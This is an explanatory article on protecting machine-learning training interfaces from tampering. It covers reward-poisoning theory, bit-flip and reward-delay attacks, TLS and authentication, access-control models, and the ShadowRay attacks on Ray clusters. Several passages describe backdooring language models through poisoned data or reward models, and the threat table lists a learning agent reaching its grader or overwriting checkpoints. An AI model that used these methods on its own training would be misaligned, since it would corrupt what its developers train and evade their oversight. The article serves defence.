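# Authentication, encryption, access control and audit logs for machine-learning training, and why detecting tampering does not undo it

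## What training interfaces are and how tampering with them works

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples or feedback instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training does this by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Nobody writes out the resulting behaviour, so a reviewer cannot read through it to find a line that does not belong. Because the behaviour depends on the examples or feedback used in training, someone who changes them can change the system without opening the file of weights.

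A training interface is any point where data, labels, rewards, updates, checkpoints, code or settings enter a learning system. In information security, something has integrity if it has not been changed without authorization. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the word to AI systems that are free of secret or unauthorized modifications to their behaviour. Tampering is an unauthorized change to anything that passes through a training interface. Poisoning means feeding a learner false or crafted data or rewards so that it learns what the attacker wants, and it does not always require a break-in. A common aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

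### The training loop

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores on its own behaviour, has nearly all of these interfaces. At each step the program (the agent) observes a state, a description of its current situation, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores what happened, and that score is the reward. An optimizer then adjusts the weights so that the policy earns more reward. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, so that training can resume after a crash. In supervised learning the model makes a prediction instead of acting, and the grader compares the prediction with a label, but the rest of the loop is the same.

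In a large system, the grader and the optimizer run on different machines, so the reward has to be sent from one to the other. Suppose it travels as a record with four fields: run 7, episode 412, step 3, value −0.1. (An episode is one complete attempt at the task.) The record crosses a network and sits in storage until the optimizer collects a batch. The optimizer uses it once, and after that its only trace is a slight shift in the weights, which remains in every later checkpoint.

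### Who can tamper with what

Banerjee and Aarne group attackers into nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations, and rate nation-states the most likely to attempt an attack. An attacker's access matters more than its identity when choosing a defence, since a foreign intelligence service that recruits an engineer gains an insider's access. In most cases the attacker is an outsider on the network, an insider with write access, or the learning agent itself.

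| Interface | Outsider on the network | Insider with write access | The learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Plants text on public pages that the developer later collects | Edits a private dataset | Produces output that returns as training data |
| Labels and rewards | Alters records in transit, or submits false user ratings | Edits stored records or the grader | Reaches the grader or its files |
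| Updates between machines | Sends false updates from a machine it controls | Changes how the system merges updates | Sends updates with a worker machine's credentials |
| Checkpoints | Replaces a file during transfer | Swaps a saved file | Overwrites a file it can reach |
| Code and settings | Corrupts a software package that the developer installs | Commits a change | Edits code it has permission to write |

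Public data is the easiest target. According to Banerjee and Aarne, one security researcher, known as "Pliny the Liberator", put text into public code repositories, and the text ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data and later let users get past the model's safety training. They also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. However, the attacker cannot tell whether the planted text will survive the developer's filters. Tampering with the smaller private datasets that developers use late in training mostly requires inside access. User ratings are an exception, because anyone can coax a bad answer out of a chatbot and give it a thumbs-up.

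Tampering with the grader affects more of the training than tampering with one score. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on the reward model, a model trained on human preferences to act as the grader. A few poisoned examples teach the reward model to give a false score whenever a trigger phrase appears, and the language model trained against it then learns to respond to the trigger too. Attackers can also tamper with updates sent between machines. In federated learning, many machines train separately and a central server merges their changes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points to attacks that exploit the merging rule as well as the learning algorithm.

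Banerjee and Aarne worry less about an attacker scrambling a checkpoint's weights than about one replacing the checkpoint with a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Developers log the model's error at each checkpoint, so scrambled weights would show up as a sudden jump. They leave bugs in the training code out of scope, though a single bug can have the same effect as many false records. For example, a stray minus sign in front of the reward makes the optimizer train for the opposite of what the grader scored.

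### Changing the reward

The usual mathematical model of this attack is very simple. The environment produces a reward $r$, the attacker adds a number $\delta$, and the learner receives $r + \delta$. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimates of how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. After each step, which takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, the learner updates one entry:

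$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the weight given to new evidence. The attacker enters the formula only through $\delta$, and the learner cannot distinguish $r+\delta$ from an untampered $r$. An attack at this stage changes the policy itself, whereas an attack on a finished system, such as doctoring the camera image used as input to a fixed policy, leaves the policy unchanged.

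Their small example is a row of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal adds 1, so the best policy is to go right from every square. The attacker wants the agent to go left from the leftmost square and bump into the wall. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of going right from that square is 0.385. Going left gives −0.1 and leaves the agent where it was, so its value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385, or 0.247, and the attacker has to overcome a gap of 0.139.

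If the agent now goes left and the attacker adds 0.2, the record arrives as +0.1 instead of −0.1. At the learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used, 0.9, the entry for going left becomes 0.1 × 0.247 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.347), which is 0.427. This exceeds 0.385, so one false record has flipped the policy on that square. In a learner this simple, the policy doesn't stay flipped by itself. If the agent bumps into the wall again and receives the true −0.1, the entry drops to 0.298. The attacker has to keep altering records to hold the policy in place, so the theory is about what an attacker can enforce in the long run when no single $\delta$ may exceed some limit $\Delta$.

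If $\Delta$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the gap, here 0.0069, the learner ends up with the right policy whatever the attacker does. If $\Delta$ is above $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the gap, here 0.132, an attack that follows a fixed rule is certain to work eventually. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker watches the learner's table and adjusts each $\delta$ to it, is far quicker, but guaranteeing its success requires a $\Delta$ of about 1 in this example. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times over 100,000 steps. Under the fixed rule with $\Delta = 0.2$, the agent departed from the attacker's policy for 9,430 steps on average, compared with about 30 under the adaptive attack with $\Delta = 1$. The time the fixed attack needs grows exponentially with the length of the row.

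The two limits do not settle whether an attack succeeds when $\Delta$ is between 0.0069 and 0.132. In the experiments, attacks with $\Delta = 0.1$ succeeded, which suggests that the upper limit is higher than it needs to be. The comparison is inexact because the proofs assume a learning rate that shrinks over time, while the experiments held it at 0.9. The adaptive attacker also needs a live view of the learner's table, which an insider might have and an outsider normally would not. The method carries over to bigger problems. On a 10 × 10 grid, the best attack forced one of its target policies in about 500 steps. Against a small neural network that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart, an attacker that had learned how to choose $\delta$ ruined performance much faster than one that subtracted 1.1 every time.

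With no limit on $\delta$, the attacker can force any policy. The conference tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how. The attacker writes down a table that gives the wanted action a value of 1 in every state and all other actions a value of 0, then runs the update rule backwards to find the rewards that would produce it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these rewards are 0.1 for the wanted action and −0.9 for any other. The learner then correctly solves the task the attacker chose.

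### The man in the middle

Real graders usually score within a limited range, so a receiver can reject a reward of 500 if scores run from 0 to 1. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how much this restricts an attacker. Their attacker is a man in the middle who can change traffic in both directions between the learner and the environment. When the learner chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the attacker may pass on a different action $a^o$. The environment returns the reward for $a^o$, and the attacker may add $\delta$ to it. The learner receives $r(s,a^o) + \delta$ and treats it as the reward for $a$.

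When rewards are unbounded, an attacker can force any target policy by changing rewards alone. The total falsification grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the attacker changes less per episode as training continues. When the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, changing only rewards can fail, and so can changing only actions. An attacker who can change both can always succeed by substituting the target action and reporting a reward of 0 whenever the learner departs from the target policy. This requires no knowledge of the environment.

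In the case where changing only rewards fails, there are two states and two steps per episode, and the attacker wants the agent to take action 1 throughout. In state A, action 1 gives a reward of 0.25 and keeps the agent there, so taking it twice gives a total of 0.5. Action 2 moves the agent to state B, where action 1 gives a reward of 0.6. The attacker can lower the reward for action 2 only to 0, so the agent still gets more by taking action 2 first (0 + 0.6) than by taking action 1 twice (0.5).

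This depends on the attacker being allowed to falsify rewards only when the agent does something other than the target action. Without this limit, the attacker could succeed by reporting 1 in place of 0.25. Rangi and colleagues impose it because the agent takes the target action nearly all the time once the attack works, so falsifying those rewards would mean interfering forever. Their result therefore concerns attacks that need little interference in the long run. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures interference in the same way and gives an exact test for a broad class of problems, those in which rewards and transitions are linear in some set of features. An optimization program computes the largest margin by which an attacker could make the target policy look best without changing that policy's own rewards, and a low-interference attack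 exists if and only if that margin is positive. In the two-state case the margin is −0.1 (0.5 minus 0.6), so no such attack exists. On simplified versions of three standard control tasks, attacks reached their goal in at least 97% of the environments that the test marked as vulnerable, and failed in 88 to 93% of those that it marked as robust.

"Robust" here means that a successful attack requires changes that are large in total. That is a sensible measure for an outsider who hopes to go unnoticed. But this requirement hardly limits an insider who can run one command over the whole store of reward records, so these theorems offer little assurance against that attacker.

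An outsider also has to learn what to send. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026), the attacker at first only eavesdrops to build a model of the system, then feeds the learner false signals that fit the model. Rani and Franceschetti also describe replay, where the attacker resends old genuine messages as if they were new, which requires no understanding of the system.

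### Hashes, tags and signatures

Three tools from cryptography recur in nearly every defence against these attacks.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message. The widely used function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, and changing −0.1 to +0.1 in the reward record produces an entirely different hash. In practice, nobody can find a different input with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so if it is sent with the record, an attacker can replace both. The receiver has to get the true hash by another route.

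An authentication tag fixes that weakness with a secret key. The grader feeds the record and the key into a function and attaches the short output to the record. The optimizer's machine, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match shows that a key holder made the record and that it is unchanged. It doesn't show an outside party which key holder made it, since either machine could have produced the tag.

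A digital signature uses two keys: a private key that the signer keeps and uses to make signatures, and a matching public key that the signer publishes so anyone can check them. This suits files that many people use but only a few should produce. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints as a defense against the model swap.

None of these tools shows that −0.1 was the right score. If the agent has fooled the grader, the grader will put a valid tag on a wrong number. An old record's tag also remains valid when someone resends it, so the receiver can detect the repeat only by checking the run, episode and step.

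### Preventing, detecting and repairing

A defence can aim to prevent a change, detect it, or repair its effects, and the same cryptographic check can serve different aims depending on what happens next. For example, when a record's authentication tag fails to match, the check has detected tampering. If the optimizer's machine then rejects the record, the check has also prevented any change to the model. If the machine logs the mismatch but trains on the record anyway, the check has only detected the tampering.

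Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, divide the defence of computer systems into preparation, prevention, response and recovery. They propose measuring it by the time from the first successful attack to the end of recovery, the worst loss of performance during that time, and the loss that remains afterwards. Detection helps shorten the time, because nobody can respond to an attack before they know about it, but reducing the remaining loss requires repair. If the optimizer used a false record at eight o'clock and an alarm went off at nine, the alarm would not change the weights, and an hour of further training would already have built on them.

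## Encrypted and authenticated channels

The reward record for run 7, episode 412, step 3 has to get from the grader's machine to the optimizer's machine. Anyone who controls a switch or another computer on the route can read the record, change it, hold it back or send records of their own. Even so, a secure channel should provide four things: secrecy, meaning nobody on the route can read the reward; origin, meaning the record came from the grader; unchanged content, meaning a reward sent as −0.1 arrives as −0.1; and freshness, meaning the optimizer's machine has not already accepted the same record. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, can provide all four, and the steps below follow its current version, TLS 1.3.

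Secrecy matters least here, because reading a reward does not change the model. It still helps, because the fastest attacks on Q-learning require the attacker to follow what the learner has learned as it trains, and reading the traffic is one way to do that.

### Setting up the keys

The two machines start without a shared secret and must create one while an attacker may be listening. They use Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both know a public number $g$ and a large prime $p$. The grader's machine picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$ (the remainder after dividing $g^a$ by $p$). The optimizer's machine picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each machine raises the number it received to its own secret power, so both arrive at $g^{ab} \bmod p$. An eavesdropper sees both messages, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared secret from them on today's computers.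 Most systems now use a version built on elliptic curves, which has the same structure.

This exchange does not prove either machine's identity to the other. A man in the middle could run one exchange with the grader and another with the optimizer, then decrypt, alter and re-encrypt every record. To prevent this, a machine signs the messages of the exchange with its private key. It also presents a certificate, a file in which an authority both machines trust confirms that the matching public key belongs to, say, "grader-2". The man in the middle does not have the grader's private key, so he cannot produce the grader's signature on his exchange with the optimizer.

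On the web, usually only the server proves its identity with a certificate. If the grader connects to the optimizer's machine as a client, ordinary TLS lets the grader verify that it has reached the right optimizer, but the optimizer's machine cannot verify who is sending the rewards. A reward channel therefore needs mutual TLS, in which both machines present certificates.

The machines then derive keys from the shared secret, with a separate key for each direction, so an attacker can't send a machine's own message back to it as if it came from the other side. The keys also change with every connection, so a message captured on an earlier connection fails under the new keys. The exception is early data, a TLS 1.3 option that lets a returning client send content before the new exchange is complete. Attackers may be able to replay that content, so a reward channel should leave the option off.

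### Why encryption alone is not enough

Many ciphers use counter mode, which generates a stream of random-looking bits from a key and a counter and combines this stream with the message using XOR. XOR (written $\oplus$) gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. If $P$ is the message and $K$ is the stream, the encrypted message is $C = P \oplus K$. The receiver XORs $C$ with the same stream to recover $P$.

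Suppose an attacker flips some of the bits of $C$, and write $D$ for the pattern of flips. The receiver then computes

$$(C \oplus D) \oplus K = P \oplus D$$

The attacker has made exactly the same flips in the message without knowing the key.

Rewards are vulnerable to this because of how computers store numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the first bit is the sign. The number +1.0 is 0x3F800000 and −1.0 is 0xBF800000, where "0x" marks a hexadecimal number and each digit after it stands for four bits. The two differ only in the first bit. With a made-up stream, the attack looks like this:

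| | Untampered | Attacker flips the first bit |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent | 3F800000 (+1.0) | 3F800000 (+1.0) |
| Stream | 5A17C3E9 | 5A17C3E9 |
| Encrypted message received | 6597C3E9 | E597C3E9 |
| Message after decryption | 3F800000 (+1.0) | BF800000 (−1.0) |

The attacker doesn't need to know the reward either, since the flip reverses the sign of whatever number is there. They only need to know the number's position in the message, which is easy to find if the record has a fixed layout. The −0.1 in the running example is stored as 0xBDCCCCCD, and the same flip turns it into +0.1. That change of 0.2 was enough to flip the Q-learner's policy on the leftmost square.

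Rejecting rewards outside the normal range does not solve this. If the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a range check would catch a reward of −1. But an attacker who flips seven bits of each reward, using the pattern 0x3F800000, turns every 1 into 0 and every 0 into 1, so all the rewards stay within range. Common checksums such as CRC don't solve it either. They change predictably when bits of the message flip, so the attacker can flip the matching bits of the encrypted checksum.

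### Sending and checking a record

Authenticated encryption hides a message and makes the receiver reject any altered copy. AES-GCM, a widely used form, combines counter mode with an authentication tag. The grader's machine encrypts the record, then uses the key to compute a 16-byte tag over the encrypted record and its unencrypted header. If an attacker flips the sign bit in transit, the tag no longer matches. Computing a new tag requires the key, and a random guess has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of being right.

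A tag alone cannot stop replay, so both machines also count the messages in each direction. Each machine uses its own count in the encryption and the tag, so TLS doesn't transmit it. Suppose the reward record is message 1,000 on the connection and an attacker sends a copy straight after it. The optimizer's machine checks the copy's tag using 1,001, and the check fails because the tag was computed using 1,000. A check also fails if the attacker deletes a message or swaps two of them.

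The count also keeps the machines from using the same stretch of stream twice. If they did, an attacker could combine the two encrypted messages to cancel out the stream, and with AES-GCM could also forge tags. Restoring a machine from a snapshot sets its count back to an earlier value, so the machine has to set up new keys before it sends anything.

When a message arrives, the optimizer's machine should make its checks in this order:

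1. Find the keys and the expected count for this connection, and confirm that the name on the sender's certificate is one that may send rewards. This establishes the origin, provided that the tag then matches.
2. Recompute the tag and compare. A match shows that the content is unchanged and that the message is the next one in order. If the tags differ, discard the message and close the connection.
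3. Decrypt the record.
4. Confirm that run 7 is the current run, and that episode 412, step 3 is still waiting for its reward.
5. Confirm that the value is a number within the grader's range, then pass it to the optimizer.

The tag check has to come before any program interprets the content, because hostile content can exploit the program that reads it. The fourth check is needed in addition to the second because the count restarts with every connection. If the grader loses its connection before it receives confirmation that the record arrived, it resends the record over a new connection. That copy has a valid tag, so without the fourth check the optimizer would use the same reward twice.

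The states and actions that travel between the learner and its environment need the same protection as the rewards. Rangi and colleagues give the example of drones learning where to patrol for poachers, who could falsify the reports that come back and change the actions the drones carry out. Checking every message is also better than checking a sample. Such attacks need less interference per episode as training continues, so someone who inspects a fixed share of the traffic would find false messages less and less often.

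### What a valid tag leaves open

An attacker who controls the grader's machine can change a reward from −0.1 to +0.1 before encryption. The machine then makes a valid tag with its own keys, so the false reward passes all five checks. An attacker who steals the grader's private key can connect from another machine and send false rewards that also pass all five.

TLS stops protecting a record once the receiving machine decrypts it. Many systems put a queue or a database between the grader and the optimizer. Separate TLS connections protect the record on its way in and out, but in between it is stored as plain text on a third machine, where someone with access can edit it. The grader can close this gap by attaching an authentication tag or signature to the record, and the optimizer's machine checks that tag or signature when it loads the batch. The tag or signature has to cover the run, episode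 and step as well as the reward value. Otherwise an attacker could move a high reward, with its genuine tag, to a different step.

Cryptography can't force a network to deliver a message. An attacker on the route can cut the connection, or corrupt messages so that the optimizer's machine closes it. The receiver can detect a missing message from the count once a later one arrives, but if the attacker stops all traffic, the receiver can't tell whether the grader is blocked, crashed or slow. TLS also sets no deadline for delivery, so if an attacker holds up a connection for an hour and then lets everything through in order, every tag will match. A timestamp inside the record lets the receiver reject late arrivals if the two clocks agree, and regular "still running" messages limit how long a silence can go unnoticed, but neither measure recovers the missing reward.

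### Rewards that arrive late

A late reward can do as much harm as a false one if the learner credits it to the wrong action, and it would pass any range check because its value is unaltered. In the row of five squares, the move that reaches the goal earns 0.9 (−0.1 for the move, plus 1). Suppose a new attempt then starts in the leftmost square, the agent goes left into the wall, and the 0.9 arrives one step late. A learner that matches each reward to the latest action will credit the 0.9 to the move into the wall. At the learning rate used before, the estimate for going left rises from 0.247 to 0.1 × 0.247 + 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.347), or 1.147, far above the 0.385 for going right.

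In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage an attacker could do by delaying rewards. Their attacker has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides which task a computer runs next, rather than the network. They point to ROS 2, a software framework for robots that has few security checks and lets users replace the scheduler. A car that learns to stay in its lane may calculate its reward from camera and position data, and a compromised scheduler can postpone that calculation. The attacker can read the learner's memory but can't write to it, so it never changes a reward's value.

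In the experiments, the attacker kept a store of recent rewards, none more than eight steps old. At each step it added the true reward to the store and gave the learner one of the stored rewards. Sarkar and colleagues compared two versions of this attack. In one, the attacker could deliver rewards in any order or drop them. In the other, secure timestamps let the learner detect any reward that arrived out of order, so the attacker could only drop or delay rewards.

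The attacker used its own Q-learning network to choose which reward to deliver. Its aim was to leave the learner with a bad final policy, but that result would only be visible after long training, so Sarkar and colleagues gave it a substitute goal that could be measured immediately. The attacker scored well if the delivered reward would push the learner towards actions the learner currently rated low.

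They tested the attacks on a standard deep Q-learning method playing two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores range from −21 to +21. Without an attack, training was highly effective in both games. When the attacker could reorder rewards freely, the learner scored close to −21 in Pong and close to zero in Breakout. Two simpler attacks, picking a stored reward at random and delaying every reward by eight steps, worked about as well. Raising the maximum delay from 8 to 16 steps made very little difference. A network that had already learned to play also lost its skill when training continued with delayed rewards.

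Enforcing the order barely helped. The learner scored near −20 in Pong instead of −21, on a scale that spans 42 points, and its score in Breakout was still far below normal. The trained attacker now did noticeably better than one that shifted rewards at random, which suggests that the order check slightly hindered an unskilled attacker.

Making the learner adopt a specific behaviour was harder than ruining its play. The attacker wanted the agent to stand still in situations where a well-trained agent would move. Random delays did not achieve this, but the trained attacker succeeded considerably more often. A simple rule also worked well. The attacker delivered the highest reward in its store when the learner favoured standing still in one of those situations, and the lowest otherwise. When the learner enforced the order of rewards, the trained attacker still succeeded more often than random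 shifting, and the gap grew during training.

These results come from two games and one family of algorithms, and the attacker could interfere at every step, so they don't show how much harm an occasional late reward does. The experiment's timestamps are also a weaker defence than the step number in the reward record, because they showed whether the rewards were in order but the learner still matched each reward to whichever step it was working on. If the record carries a step number and the tag covers it, the learner can match the reward to the right step whenever it arrives, and an attacker who delays or drops it leaves that step without a reward.

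Sarkar and colleagues did not test this stronger check, and it would not always work against their attacker. If the scheduler delays the reward calculation itself, the reward for step 3 might be calculated from the camera image of step 8, and a correct label would not help. They expect that keeping states and rewards synchronized will often require hardware support.

### What training software does today

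PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for training neural networks, moves data between machines with a package called torch.distributed, which provides none of the protections described above. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, the distributed features have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted, for performance reasons, and are intended only for internal communication. They also accept connections from anywhere and execute any workload they receive. Anyone who can reach such a program over the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started it. If that user has access to the model's weights, an attacker could change them directly and would not need to flip a bit in a reward.

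This wording shipped with version 2.6 and seems to describe the newest release too. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 on September 2, 2026, with many changes to the distributed package, but none that encrypt or authenticate its traffic. The *Security* page for vLLM, a popular program that runs language models, repeats the policy's main points and calls the insecure default known and intentional.

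Python programs often exchange objects in a format that can contain instructions to run on loading, so a hostile message can take over the machine that opens it. Version 2.14 makes this attack harder by letting programs restrict what they load when they exchange objects, with a setting called weights_only. The setting does not show who sent a message, so it would allow a reward of +0.1 whether it came from the grader or an attacker.

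Another new feature lets one machine read or write another's memory without a matching call from the program on the other side. PyTorch suggests using it for tasks such as transferring weights. If rewards or updates arrived this way, there would be no receive step at which to check a tag, so the program would have to check the data in memory before the optimizer used it.

Operators mostly rely on private networks instead. vLLM's security guidance is to put the machines on an isolated network and use firewalls to block all ports except those they need. Debian, a Linux distribution, classed a report that attackers could run code through PyTorch's distributed features as a non-issue (*CVE-2024-48063*), because the documentation limits these features to internal communication. Ray, a framework for running jobs across many machines, has long accepted jobs without authentication on the assumption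 that its network is isolated.

A service meant to be reachable only on a private network can be exposed without anyone making an obvious mistake. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a vLLM service that moved stored intermediate results between machines. Operators could assign the service a private network address, and the developers intended it to be reachable only there. But TCPStore, the underlying PyTorch component, listened on every network interface the machine had, regardless of that setting. Attackers who could reach it could send a malicious object and take control of the server. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) rates the flaw as moderate and notes that Red Hat's products restrict vLLM machines to an isolated network by default.

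An API key can also protect less of a server than its operator expects. When vLLM serves a reward model, the operator can require a key for scoring requests sent to /v1/score, but the same server also accepts them at /score without a key. An attacker who can reach the server could use /score to learn which answers earn high scores. The command that pauses text generation doesn't need a key either, so if the grader is a language model that writes out its verdicts, the attacker could hold up the rewards with one request. The vLLM project recommends placing a proxy in front of the server that allows requests only to chosen addresses on it.

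Some related software supports TLS, usually as an option. NVIDIA's *TLS Configuration* covers Dynamo, which serves finished models rather than training them. Traffic between the machines that accept requests and the machines that run the model is plain text unless operators turn on TLS. Even with TLS on, a separate channel for internal events is unencrypted in one of its two configurations. For programs without TLS support, operators can run a small proxy beside each one and have the proxies use mutual TLS with each other.

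Link encryption works at a lower level and requires no changes to PyTorch. WireGuard and IPsec encrypt traffic between two machines, while MACsec typically encrypts it between a machine and its switch. In fast GPU clusters, however, network cards often move data directly between the memories of different machines, bypassing the operating system, where WireGuard normally runs. Protecting that traffic requires encryption in the network cards or switches. With MACsec, the switches handle the data as plain text, so an attacker who controls a switch can still alter it.

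The performance argument against encryption is strongest for the updates that machines exchange during training, which can amount to gigabytes per step, although the slowdown depends on the hardware and the workload. It is much weaker for rewards, because a record with four four-byte fields takes up only 16 bytes and its authentication tag another 16. A developer could reasonably send the large updates unencrypted over a private network and authenticate only the rewards, but this would do little good if the attacker could also reach a PyTorch port on the optimizer's machine.

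Link encryption also identifies machines rather than programs. If the grader shares a machine with other software, any program there that can open a connection to the optimizer can send a reward, and the link will encrypt and authenticate it like any other traffic. Mutual TLS can distinguish the grader from those programs, but only if they cannot read the grader's private key.

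## Control over which people and services may write

A valid certificate lets the optimizer's machine authenticate "grader-2" as the sender of the reward record. Authorization then determines what grader-2 may change, such as whether it may send rewards for run 7 or overwrite a checkpoint. If a system only authenticates its callers, each of them can change everything.

An authorization rule specifies a caller, an action and an object, for example "grader-2 may add reward records to run 7". The machine that stores the records looks for a rule that permits the request and refuses if it finds none. A grader needs to add records but never to edit them. If its rule permits only adding, an attacker who takes over the grader at step 500 can send false rewards from then on but can't change the −0.1 reward recorded at step 3.

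### Fewer writers and a second approval

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their job requires. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. A common form is two-person approval. For example, one engineer proposes a change to the grader, and the change takes effect only after another engineer approves it.

Some made-up numbers give an idea of how much these rules can help. Suppose each engineer's account has a 1% chance per year of falling into an attacker's hands, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker can change the grader within the year is then:

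| | One account is enough | Two accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 engineers can write | 18% | 1.7% |
| 3 engineers can write | 3% | 0.03% |

Assuming independence understates the risk. One phishing campaign or one flaw in the login system can compromise several accounts at once, and an attacker with a single account may get an honest colleague to approve a change without reading it.

The approval also has to cover the exact content of the change, for instance by including its hash. Otherwise, the author could edit the code after the colleague approved it. No single person should be able to switch off the approval rule, but an administrator of a code repository often can.

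A long training run produces too many rewards for people to approve individually. They can instead approve the grader's code and permissions, and the grader then writes records without further review. A second person who reads the code may also catch honest mistakes, such as a stray minus sign in front of the reward.

### Biba and Clark–Wilson

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives every program and every piece of data a level of trust. Write $I(s)$ for the level of a program and $I(o)$ for the level of the data. In the strict version of the model, two rules apply:

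$$\text{read only if } I(o) \ge I(s) \qquad\qquad \text{write only if } I(o) \le I(s)$$

The write rule stops a program that collects web pages from altering the grader's code. The read rule prevents indirect corruption, in which a trusted program reads bad data and copies it into a trusted file.

Developers deliberately break the read rule when they train a model, because the optimizer reads text that strangers wrote and produces weights that the developers want to trust. Biba also described a looser version, the low-water-mark policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Under that policy, a model trained on public web pages is only as trustworthy as those pages. This describes the risk fairly, since 250 planted documents can be enough for a backdoor, but it leaves the developer without a trusted model to release.

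David Clark and David Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, based their model on business bookkeeping. Users can change protected data only by running a certified procedure, and the system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. For example, a clerk can post a payment but can't open the ledger file and type in a new balance. A certified procedure must also check untrusted input and either convert it into protected data or reject it. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, and every run leaves an entry in a log that programs can only add to.

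In a training system, the data filter and the grader are procedures of this kind. The filter reads untrusted web pages, the grader reads the agent's untrusted answers, and the optimizer relies on what they write. In the table below, Biba's levels determine who is trusted enough to write, and Clark and Wilson's procedures determine how they may do so.

| Item | Trust level | Who may read | Who may write, and how |
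|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Low | Data filter | Collection program, which adds files but can't edit old ones |
| Labels and rewards | Middle | Optimizer | Grader, through a program that checks the run, episode, step and range |
| Grader code | High | Engineers, grader's machine | Merge program, after one engineer proposes a change and another approves it |
| Training settings | High | Engineers, optimizer | Merge program, on the same terms |
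| Checkpoints | Middle | Optimizer, evaluators | Training job, which creates new files but can't overwrite old ones |

The optimizer works at the middle level, so it can read the settings but not change them. It reads only the filtered copy of the raw data. Releasing a checkpoint to the public requires one more checked procedure, which tests the model and raises it to the high level.

Biba's rules alone would let the learning agent, which is at the lowest level, read the grader's code, because they only stop bad data from flowing upwards. In the table, the agent still cannot read the code, because an agent that can read its grader can look for mistakes to exploit. Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue that attackers who know how a data filter works can craft poisoned data that passes it.

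The weak point in Clark and Wilson's model is certification. An accountant can check that a procedure keeps the books balanced, but nobody can yet certify that a filter catches all poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would still get enough through by planting about 287 million tokens (short pieces of text) in a training set of 100 trillion, or 0.00029% of the total.

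### Ray's open job interface

Users submit jobs to a Ray cluster, which is a group of machines, through one interface. A job can be any program or command, so when the interface required no authentication, anyone who could reach it could change whatever the account running Ray could change. If that account can change the grader, the data and the checkpoints, a cluster without authentication cannot enforce any of the distinctions in the table.

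In March 2024, Oligo Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, reported that attackers had been using the open interface for at least seven months. Oligo called the flaw ShadowRay, and MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, uses that name for the campaign. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed that it was a flaw, because Ray is meant to run submitted code and operators are supposed to keep it on a protected network. Many security scanners ignore disputed flaws, so operators who relied on one of these got no warning. Many operators also had Ray's control page open to the internet, and some official setup guides encouraged making it reachable on every network interface.

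Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners, but they also stole password hashes and opened reverse shells, connections from the victim's machine that let the attacker run commands on it. Excessive privileges made matters worse. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights, and some held credentials for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that allowed the holder to overwrite existing models. Under the principle of least privilege, a job that only downloads models should have a read-only credential.

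*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also written for Oligo, describes a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their code on every machine in a cluster, then used the captured clusters to find new victims. The attackers limited mining to about 60% of the processors to avoid notice, killed rival miners and often legitimate work, stole database passwords and launched attacks meant to overwhelm other websites. When their commands failed, they read the error messages in Ray's job history and sent corrected commands. One machine had access to a network drive holding 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, including some decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. The earlier investigation had counted a few thousand.

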